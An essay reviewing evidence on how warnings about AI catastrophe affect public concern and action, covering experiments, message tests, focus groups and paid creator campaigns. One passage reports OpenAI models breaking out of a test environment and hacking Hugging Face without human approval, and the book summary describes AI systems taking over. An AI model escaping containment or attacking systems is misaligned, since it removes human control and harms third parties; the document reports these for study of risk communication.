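The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Participants were randomly assigned to see five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat, its current harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups.

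Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. The February experiment had a single question about how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi decided this question mixed up two things, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

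| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
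| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few p-values will probably fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

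The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the effect was no longer reliable after adjustment.

### The distraction hypothesis

Critics of catastrophe warnings argue that they draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing, and some add that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis. They cite, among other texts, a 2023 *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

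Six of the seven estimates in the table show higher ratings of present harms after catastrophe headlines, whereas the critics' view of readers implies lower ones, although only one of the six increases was statistically significant. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in May, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in June with a larger sample. The May sample was half British and the June sample entirely American, so the headlines may have had this effect in Britain, but one result that failed to replicate is weak support for the critics' hypothesis.

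Present harms also remained the greater worry, and five headlines about catastrophe did not come close to changing that. Participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than of causing a catastrophe, and more likely to do so within ten years. This fits the message tests in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), where existential risk did worst of all the themes.

Strangely, participants rated the impact of an AI catastrophe, if it happened, about as high as the impact of present harms or of AI's benefits. It is hard to believe that people consider human extinction no more significant than biased software, so they may not have taken the scenario seriously enough to weigh it. If so, campaigners can't assume that the severity of extinction is obvious to everyone.

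The experiments address the critics' claim only as it applies to individual readers. A person can rate two dangers as serious at once, but a Senate committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time to examine hiring software, and a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

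Even for measuring effects on individuals, a better test would make people weigh the two kinds of danger against each other, for example by dividing a fixed budget between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, but their published test of the hypothesis uses the ratings.

Present harms also have an advantage over catastrophe because they have real victims. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which people read stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable person raised it more than stories about numbers of people, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Campaigners have no real victim of AI extinction to describe, which may be one reason why a fictional employee left to die in a test helped so much to spread Drew Spartz's video.

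### A frightening article, a hopeful one and a mixed one

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of what people read, whereas Johanna Roniger varied the tone in an Oxford master's dissertation that predates 2025. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The fearful article focused on the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope.

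The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Asked to rate the existential risk on a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of people who read the fearful article chose "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low". The fearful article would have raised perceived risk even more if readers had not found it less credible than the others.

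Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked participants whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support, and the hopeful one raised it most, although the differences between the three were too small to be reliable. The hopeful article did well at least partly because readers found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work. Lower fear doesn't explain its result, since people who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation.

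That belief is called response efficacy, and it may matter even more for AI than it did in the health studies. Smokers already know that quitting helps, but few Americans have any idea whether an agency could keep a powerful AI system under control, so an article that gives them a reason to think one could offers them new information.

Roniger's third question was about a six-month pause in some AI development, a prominent proposal in 2023. The fearful article had the clearest effect here. Fear was associated with more support for a pause, and hope with less. This is likely because readers who have just learned that safety work is going well see less need to stop. Similarly, Hornsey and Fielding found that good news about carbon emissions made people less motivated to cut them.

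So the right tone depends on what the campaign wants. A campaign for an agency has some reason to describe what the agency could do, while one for a pause or a ban, such as ControlAI's, might lose support by sounding too reassuring. But the hopeful article raised confidence in efforts to make AI safer, not in a pause. Roniger didn't test a frightening article that also argued a pause would work, and the health studies suggest that such an article might do better than either article she tested.

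Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also wrote the articles herself, one for each tone, so something other than tone may explain her results. They are better treated as ideas to test than as a basis for designing a campaign.

Other evidence also suggests that worry and support for policy can move separately. Roniger noted that Republicans perceived more risk than other people but were less supportive of regulating AI. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. This study is only a parallel, because job loss is a milder threat than extinction and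 a safety net would do nothing about extinction.

### Surveys before and after

The studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Roniger compared readers with people who had read nothing. Many studies of AI warnings have no such comparison group. In those studies, researchers ask the same people the same question before and after the message and treat any change as its effect.

Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, ran the earliest of these studies in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Before and after reading an article or watching a video, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles, but they featured Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, so the difference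 may be due to the speakers and not the format.

Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports a second round, from April 2023, which tested seven media items on 350 Americans. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the increases were smallest for two items from Fox News, the outlet participants trusted least. A Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, raised the extinction estimate by 11 points, more than any other item.

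Before showing people anything, the group also asked them to name three events that might cause human extinction. About 7% mentioned AI in the first round and 12% in the second, after four months of news about ChatGPT. News events may therefore do more than most campaigns to make people think of AI as a threat.

Neither round measured how long the effects lasted. The first report cites research suggesting that about half would persist. That now looks optimistic, given how much of the effect had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants.

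A more basic problem is that answers to questions like these shift even when the message is irrelevant. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, asking how likely advanced AI was to wipe out or disempower humanity before and after showing each person one short argument. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 points.

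One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music. Participants rated it more compelling than most of the real arguments, and their estimates changed in much the same way as after the others. Without the dummy, the researchers could easily have overestimated the effect of the real arguments.

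In a first round with 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments underneath. Of the 40, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. After the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

The argument from expert opinion, which mentioned that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, did worst. One reader of the results suggested that the figure may have been reassuring, because the median participant had started at 11%. Warnings from people in authority also had trouble in the focus groups of Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), where warnings from the heads of AI companies convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives.

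### The Harvard event

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Soares is president. They argue that developers can't choose exactly what aims their AI systems acquire in training, and that a system much more capable than people, with aims of its own, would use the world's resources for those aims and leave nobody alive. They call for a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. The title makes an extreme threat, but the word "If" implies that it can be avoided.

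Soares presented the argument at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions from the audience. One of the objections Kestin had collected beforehand was that models trained on human writing may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have, and so be easier to make safe.

About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match before-and-after survey answers for 89 of them. The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead "largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

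The 20-point rise in the median makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range, so the median rose 20 points when the middle answer moved up by one range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. The mean, which rose by about six points, is the better summary.

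The effect was much larger among people who were new to the subject:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts means little, since only two of the ten changed their answer. The pattern in the other rows is more believable, because someone who has already heard an argument has less to learn from hearing it again. If it holds more widely, a campaign would change more opinions by reaching new people than by addressing its existing followers. But people rated their familiarity only after the event, when an hour of argument may have changed their sense of how much they had known.

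Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares found that people who changed their estimates tended to gain confidence, and they interpret this as a sign that the audience was updating its beliefs and not just becoming confused. That may be right, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could produce the same pattern.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with this title, and nearly all of them agreed with the 2023 extinction statement when they arrived, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. There was no control group, and although the survey was anonymous, people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to give him the answer he wanted. Nobody contacted the audience again. Soares also co-wrote the paper, even though the survey was evaluating his own talk.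 The paper lists most of these limits.

### AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four short texts. Three were warnings: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one by the technologist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a Wired article about malicious use of AI that did not mention extinction.

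Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the emotional scenario raised it no more than the Wired article did. Field thinks experts hold settled worldviews, in which AI is either a tool people control or an agent they may not be able to control, and that a short text is unlikely to shift someone from one to the other.

This result may come from the sample, so it doesn't show that experts can't be persuaded. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. Some answers also had little room to rise, because 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

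In Field's survey, experts who knew less about AI safety concepts also tended to worry less about catastrophe. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, in which case explaining the concepts would reduce it. But the causation could equally run the other way, since people who already worry about a danger are more likely to read about it.

### Lasting concern, fatalism and action

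None of the researchers who tested messages about AI catastrophe followed up with participants, so no one knows whether the added concern lasted a week. They also didn't measure fatalism or reactance, so these studies didn't test whether such messages make people give up or get angry at the messenger.

Some studies came close to measuring fatalism. Roniger's question about whether regulation would work is nearly the opposite of a question about fatalism, but it covers only one remedy. The Harvard question can't reveal fatalism because it was about what would happen if nobody stopped the companies. Someone who answered 90% might have despaired or started campaigning.

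The closest evidence of reactance comes from objections that researchers asked people to write. One expert in Field's survey complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", but Field had asked what was wrong with the reading, so the answer doesn't show that the reading provoked anger. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why people rejected the 2023 extinction statement. It raises the possibility that comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war provokes a backlash, but acknowledges that its data don't establish this.

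There is almost as little evidence about whether people act. Roniger's fearful and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read more about AI risk and to talk about it in the next six months, but she didn't check whether they did. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their measures, but their article doesn't report whether the headlines affected signing.

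*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages about AI, automation and jobs on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. This statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points.

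About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of these people again. The groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen. These events may have overwhelmed any effect, though a campaign about AI would also have to compete with such events.

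The petitions were real and hosted on Change.org. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did when given a link at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about stated intentions such as those Roniger measured.

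## Advocates' message tests: which AI risks people say would move them

Advocacy groups' own tests mostly record what people say they would do, and far fewer people sign a petition than say they would. In October 2025 the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, asked 1,063 Americans which warnings about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In their report, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, warnings about jobs did best, and warnings about children were also near the top. Warnings about existential risk had the lowest average of the six themes.

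The test used 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The messages about children did about equally well regardless of wording, and they also appealed to people without children.

The organizations ran the test themselves, and earlier that year the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* had argued that AI was about to become a mainstream concern because people expected it to harm their families, jobs and mental health. This doesn't invalidate the result, since the respondents made the choices. But the organizations wrote all 18 messages, so the ranking depends partly on how well they wrote about each theme.

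### How maximum difference scaling works

The test used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Researchers use this method because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate nearly all of them highly.

The 1,063 people answered 15,945 questions. With four messages per question, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people had picked at random, they would have chosen each message as most compelling about 886 times and as least compelling equally often. The simplest score subtracts a message's "least" picks from its "most" picks and divides the result by its number of appearances. For example, a hypothetical message with 1,200 "most" picks and 600 "least" picks would score +17%, and one with the reverse would score −17%.

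These scores are only relative. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero, and some must be negative however good the messages are. A person who finds all four messages in a question dull still has to call one the most compelling. The test also had no control group that read no message, so it can't show whether any message would make people more likely to act.

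MaxDiff ranks warnings against each other, but it can't show campaigners how much effect each one has. Suppose 5 people in 100 would sign a petition without reading anything, 11 would sign after a warning about extinction and 15 after a warning about jobs. The extinction warning would rank below the jobs warning even though it more than doubled the number of signatures. The ranking would be the same if the extinction warning had no effect and the jobs warning had almost none.

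Three sentences are also a small sample of what a campaign might say about a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, a line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero. The paper concludes that the theme matters more than the wording, but this example suggests that one badly chosen sentence can lower a theme's ranking.

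Message tests also don't check whether a message is true. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that measured how far an advertisement moved voters towards Democratic candidates. The script said that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and ITIF says this figure has no credible basis. ITIF is a think tank that often argues against regulating technology, so it had its own reasons to object. Even so, a campaign that picks whatever scores highest will sometimes pick an exaggeration, as happens with titles chosen for clicks.

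### Does fear of death explain the ranking?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The first has the weakest support.

It relies on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people control their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's worldview. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that worldview and resist anything that challenges it. The paper uses this theory to predict that a message as bold as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch attention and then provoke this defence.

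In the classic experiment, American students wrote about either their own death or a neutral subject such as television. They then judged two writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticized it. Thinking about death was supposed to make them favour the patriotic writer more strongly.

Klein, Cook and colleagues, in *Many Labs 4*, could not reproduce this result, with or without help from the original researchers. Across 21 laboratories and more than 2,000 people, the average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* analysed the same data in many different ways, and most gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.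 Several hundred earlier studies reported such effects, and some psychologists still think they are real, but the effects are a poor basis for advice to campaigners.

Another part of the theory has held up better. In *Registered Replication Report*, 22 laboratories tested 3,447 people and found that researchers can prompt thoughts of death, with the strongest effect when those thoughts are measured straight away. A warning about extinction may therefore make people think about dying, but there is much less evidence that this makes them reject the warning.

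The theory also fits the message test badly. If any reminder of death put people off, warnings about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly, but they did better than warnings about inequality, mental health or existential risk. In focus groups, people who were worried about children also kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that terror management affects how people react to warnings about AI.

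The argument about exponential growth applies more to long scenarios such as AI 2027, which describe AI systems speeding up their own development, than to a one-sentence warning. The third reason fits the results best, since most people have a job or know a child. In the 63-country climate experiment, the message about disasters in the participant's own region also raised belief in climate change the most.

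The paper supports this reason with Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, whereas searches for "AI regulation" rose after news of Adam Raine's death in August 2025. This shows that a widely reported tragedy can draw attention to regulation. But searches partly follow news coverage, and extinction has had no comparable event.

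### A real incident in place of a warning

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human had approved the attack, according to *The Impact*, a newsletter from the campaign consultancy MF Strategies. The government had already asked OpenAI to delay the release of one of the models.

The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August. These were dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they hear it.

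The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced those warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Both liberals and conservatives now found catastrophe plausible, whereas the July groups had tended to dismiss it as conjecture.

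The incident probably helped, but Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between the rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the incident's effect. The August version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Focus groups are also too small to measure how common a reaction is, and participants influence one another.

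Both versions of the script proposed specific rules, including government tests of AI systems, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and tighter export controls on chips. In July people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted the rules would work because they thought companies would ignore them or the government would enforce them badly. One woman, who asked "Who's regulating the regulators?", doubted what Witte calls response efficacy.

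If this result holds outside the groups, a campaign for testing and incident reports doesn't first have to convince people that AI could kill everyone. A campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence is harder, because that danger is the main reason for the ban. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement, but the groups did not discuss a ban.

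Engagious's report doesn't name a sponsor, but its search for a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" suggests a client who wants regulation. The groups also heard a script from the other side, and people didn't believe its optimistic claims about health, food and the economy. Engagious called many of the script's arguments weak, and an AI company with a large advertising budget would probably find better ones.

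### Personalized scenarios

Advocates can point to real incidents for only a few of the dangers from advanced AI, so some researchers are trying to get people to imagine a danger in their own lives. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2026) tested a program that helps people write a story about what a possible future would mean for them. The program asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening scene and suggests short continuations as they write. The researchers tested it on two topics unrelated to AI.

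The first experiment split 1,007 Americans into three groups. One used the program to imagine waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training scientists. The second read a professionally written story about a girl whose cancer a new treatment had cured. The third used the program to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment used the same design with 894 people, but its topic was a cyberattack on satellites. The table gives the program's effects in standard deviations.

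| | Compared with reading a story | Compared with irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the issue felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security: how close the issue felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The program made both issues feel closer by similar amounts, but it changed attitudes far more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years. They didn't vary how settled opinions were, so this explanation is untested. AI risk could resemble either case, because AI is constantly in the news but many people are still forming a view on whether it could cause a catastrophe.

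Making a danger feel close did not reliably change what people wanted the government to do, which complicates the advice to make AI risk personal. Some participants said they became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Others rejected the scenario, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". That complaint would be more common with extinction. Writers could not describe their own lives after extinction, but they could imagine the months before it or a world in which people had lost control to AI systems.

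Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after the writing task, so their results don't show how long the changes lasted. A campaign would also struggle to get millions of people to spend six or seven minutes writing a story, which the participants were paid to do.

### How a theme can rank last and still raise concern

Existential risk ranked last in the message test, while in experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. Both results can hold, because the experiments compared people who had read a warning with people who hadn't, whereas the message test used MaxDiff to compare warnings with one another.

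The studies also gave people different amounts to read. A single sentence about extinction gives skeptical readers no argument for believing it. Wilson, an advocate, ran a small pilot study in which people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The study had no comparison group, and people are poor judges of how much their own views have changed, but the result fits the other evidence that a longer argument can raise concern. The Engagious groups also suggest that extinction warnings fail partly because people find the danger implausible, which a good example or explanation can change.

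A theme's average score can also hide a minority who respond strongly to the theme. For a campaign, a few thousand letters to legislators from committed supporters may matter more than mild agreement from millions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* notes that warnings of mortal danger moved members of the AI safety community to act, but it treats those people as unusual. It would be useful to know how many people outside that community respond the same way.

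The ranking also varies with the test. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized trial from March 2026, in which the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. Extinction again came last, but job loss did much worse than in the American test, which did not include the environment. The top score of exactly 100 suggests this index is also relative, in which case 14 doesn't mean extinction moved 14% of people.

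The result on jobs may be weaker partly because people see losing a job as their own problem. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about work but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and they rarely connected the danger with politics. Someone can therefore find a warning about jobs compelling without wanting to write to a legislator.

Social Change Lab set out to help AI safety campaigners. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it requested $52,750 and listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders. This link to climate campaigning is a good reason for a group without one to repeat the test, though it doesn't show that anyone tilted the test towards environmental harm.

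More than a quarter of the people in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence of action than a stated preference, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others.

Stated preferences can be a poor guide to which message works best, as well as to how many people will act. In Battiston and colleagues' study of AI and jobs, people who had read no political statement could choose between three petitions, and 17% said they would sign the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. But among everyone in the study who actually signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. Some signers had read political statements, which may explain part of the difference.

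Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, compared opinion and action on a larger scale. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models talked to people about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was weak in both experiments (0.05 and 0.18).

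Giving people information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their opinions. It was the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, but it still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for the best approach, which combined all the techniques. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already did.

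The study compared ways of persuading people rather than different AI risks, so it can't show whether warnings about extinction or about jobs would get more signatures. It does give campaigners a reason to test messages separately on people who have never thought about AI risk and people who already fear it. A warning about extinction could do little to move the first group but still prompt the second to write letters.

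## Paid videos and a creators' bootcamp: buying reach and counting it

Most groups that warn about AI have small audiences of their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. A single video that ControlAI paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's YouTube science channel, drew 1.8 million with ControlAI as a sponsor.

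### From elites to audiences

For about ten years, wealthy donors who worried about AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants meant to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Many of the people they supported found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Buying the public's attention is newer and has cost much less so far. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched a fund for digital media in 2025. By April 2026 the fund had paid for 30 projects, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety launched three initiatives to recruit creators and the music industry. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the center's newsletter that month, also announced Team Human, a public movement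 for an international agreement to slow AI down.

A sponsor gets access to an audience that trusts the presenter, but the presenter may not share the sponsor's views. Green told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Some of the videos these groups pay for don't mention extinction and instead cover subjects such as how fast AI is improving, so not everyone who watches a sponsored video sees a warning.

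Donors also pay individual creators directly. In August 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips from interviews about AI on TikTok and YouTube, asked donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, for $2,000 a week. He expected 500,000 views a week in a good case, or $4 per thousand, and estimated that TikTok advertising costs $5 to $15 per thousand. His cautious forecast was 325,000 views a week, or about $6 per thousand, near the low end of the advertising range. He later reported 2.4 million views in two weeks, or about $1.70 per thousand.

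Trazzi's most popular clips were seldom the starkest warnings. A clip of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, talking about what AI would do in the next year or two got 1.2 million views, and one of Sam Altman explaining that a court could obtain people's ChatGPT logs got 600,000. A clip of Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence got 68,000. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that some of the most-watched clips barely touched on AI safety and that none had a call to action.

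The Frame Fellowship, based in San Francisco, trains creators. *The quest to find the next big communicators in ai safety*, by one of its founders, describes the first round, which ran from January to March 2026. Frame chose 11 people from more than 150 applicants and gave them money, studio space and advice from established YouTubers for eight weeks. At least 60% of what they made had to be about AI's effects on society, including workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The fellows made over 260 pieces, which received an estimated 7 million views.

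That is about as many views as four sponsored SciShow episodes would bring. But Frame aims to build careers, so views during the course are a poor measure of its success. Its founder also reports that 60% of the fellows later received funding or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. This shows that AI safety groups liked the fellows' work, but not whether audiences did. A second round was due to run from August to November 2026.

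### Plz Don't Kill Us

The oddest of these projects was a camp in July 2026, when nearly 60 creators moved into Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley, for a month. Some had large followings, and many had never made videos. The fullest account is *Plz Don't Kill Us*, named after the camp and published in Transformer, a publication about AI whose publisher also trains journalists to cover the subject.

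The writer Aella and Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven, came up with the camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, paid part of the cost. Fellows lived there rent-free and had to post a video at least 15 seconds long every day. Anyone who missed the 11:59 pm deadline had to leave. If all of them lasted the month, they posted roughly 1,800 videos.

Fellows could make videos about anything, not just AI, provided the videos weren't "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. The organizers worked hard to convince them of this. The organizers thought viewers could tell when a creator was reciting a cause, and would trust creators who had built a following in their own way when those creators did bring up AI. They also wanted to know some future celebrities they could call on for help.

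80,000 Hours gives a reason to doubt the value of that last aim. Green urged his followers to watch its video about Elon Musk's chatbot twice so that YouTube would recommend it more. 80,000 Hours noticed no effect on views, though many new subscribers mentioned him.

The camp's most successful video about AI was a TikTok by Avisha NessAiver, already an experienced science communicator. It debunked misinformation about how much water data centres use, and got more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes. Its accuracy reflects well on NessAiver and on the rule against misinformation. But the camp set out to spread concern about AI, and this video told viewers that one such concern was overblown. The correction also has no bearing on the risk of extinction.

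Avalon Warren came closer to what the organizers hoped for. More than 1.3 million people followed her, mostly for videos on hair, makeup and fashion, and she posted about the OpenAI models that had hacked Hugging Face. But most fellows never had a hit, and the camp's most-watched video was a joke about a woman telling her best friend that she had texted her ex-boyfriend.

One of the organizers, known as keltan, hoped that the camp would get more views per dollar than advertising. Transformer reports neither the total views nor the budget, so its readers can't check whether it did. To match advertising at Trazzi's prices, the camp would have needed between 7 and 20 million views for every $100,000 it cost. Whether it reached that number may depend on whether views of the joke about the ex-boyfriend are included. When Transformer published its account, after the camp had ended, the organizers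 had not done a full review, but their website already had an "apply for next time" button.

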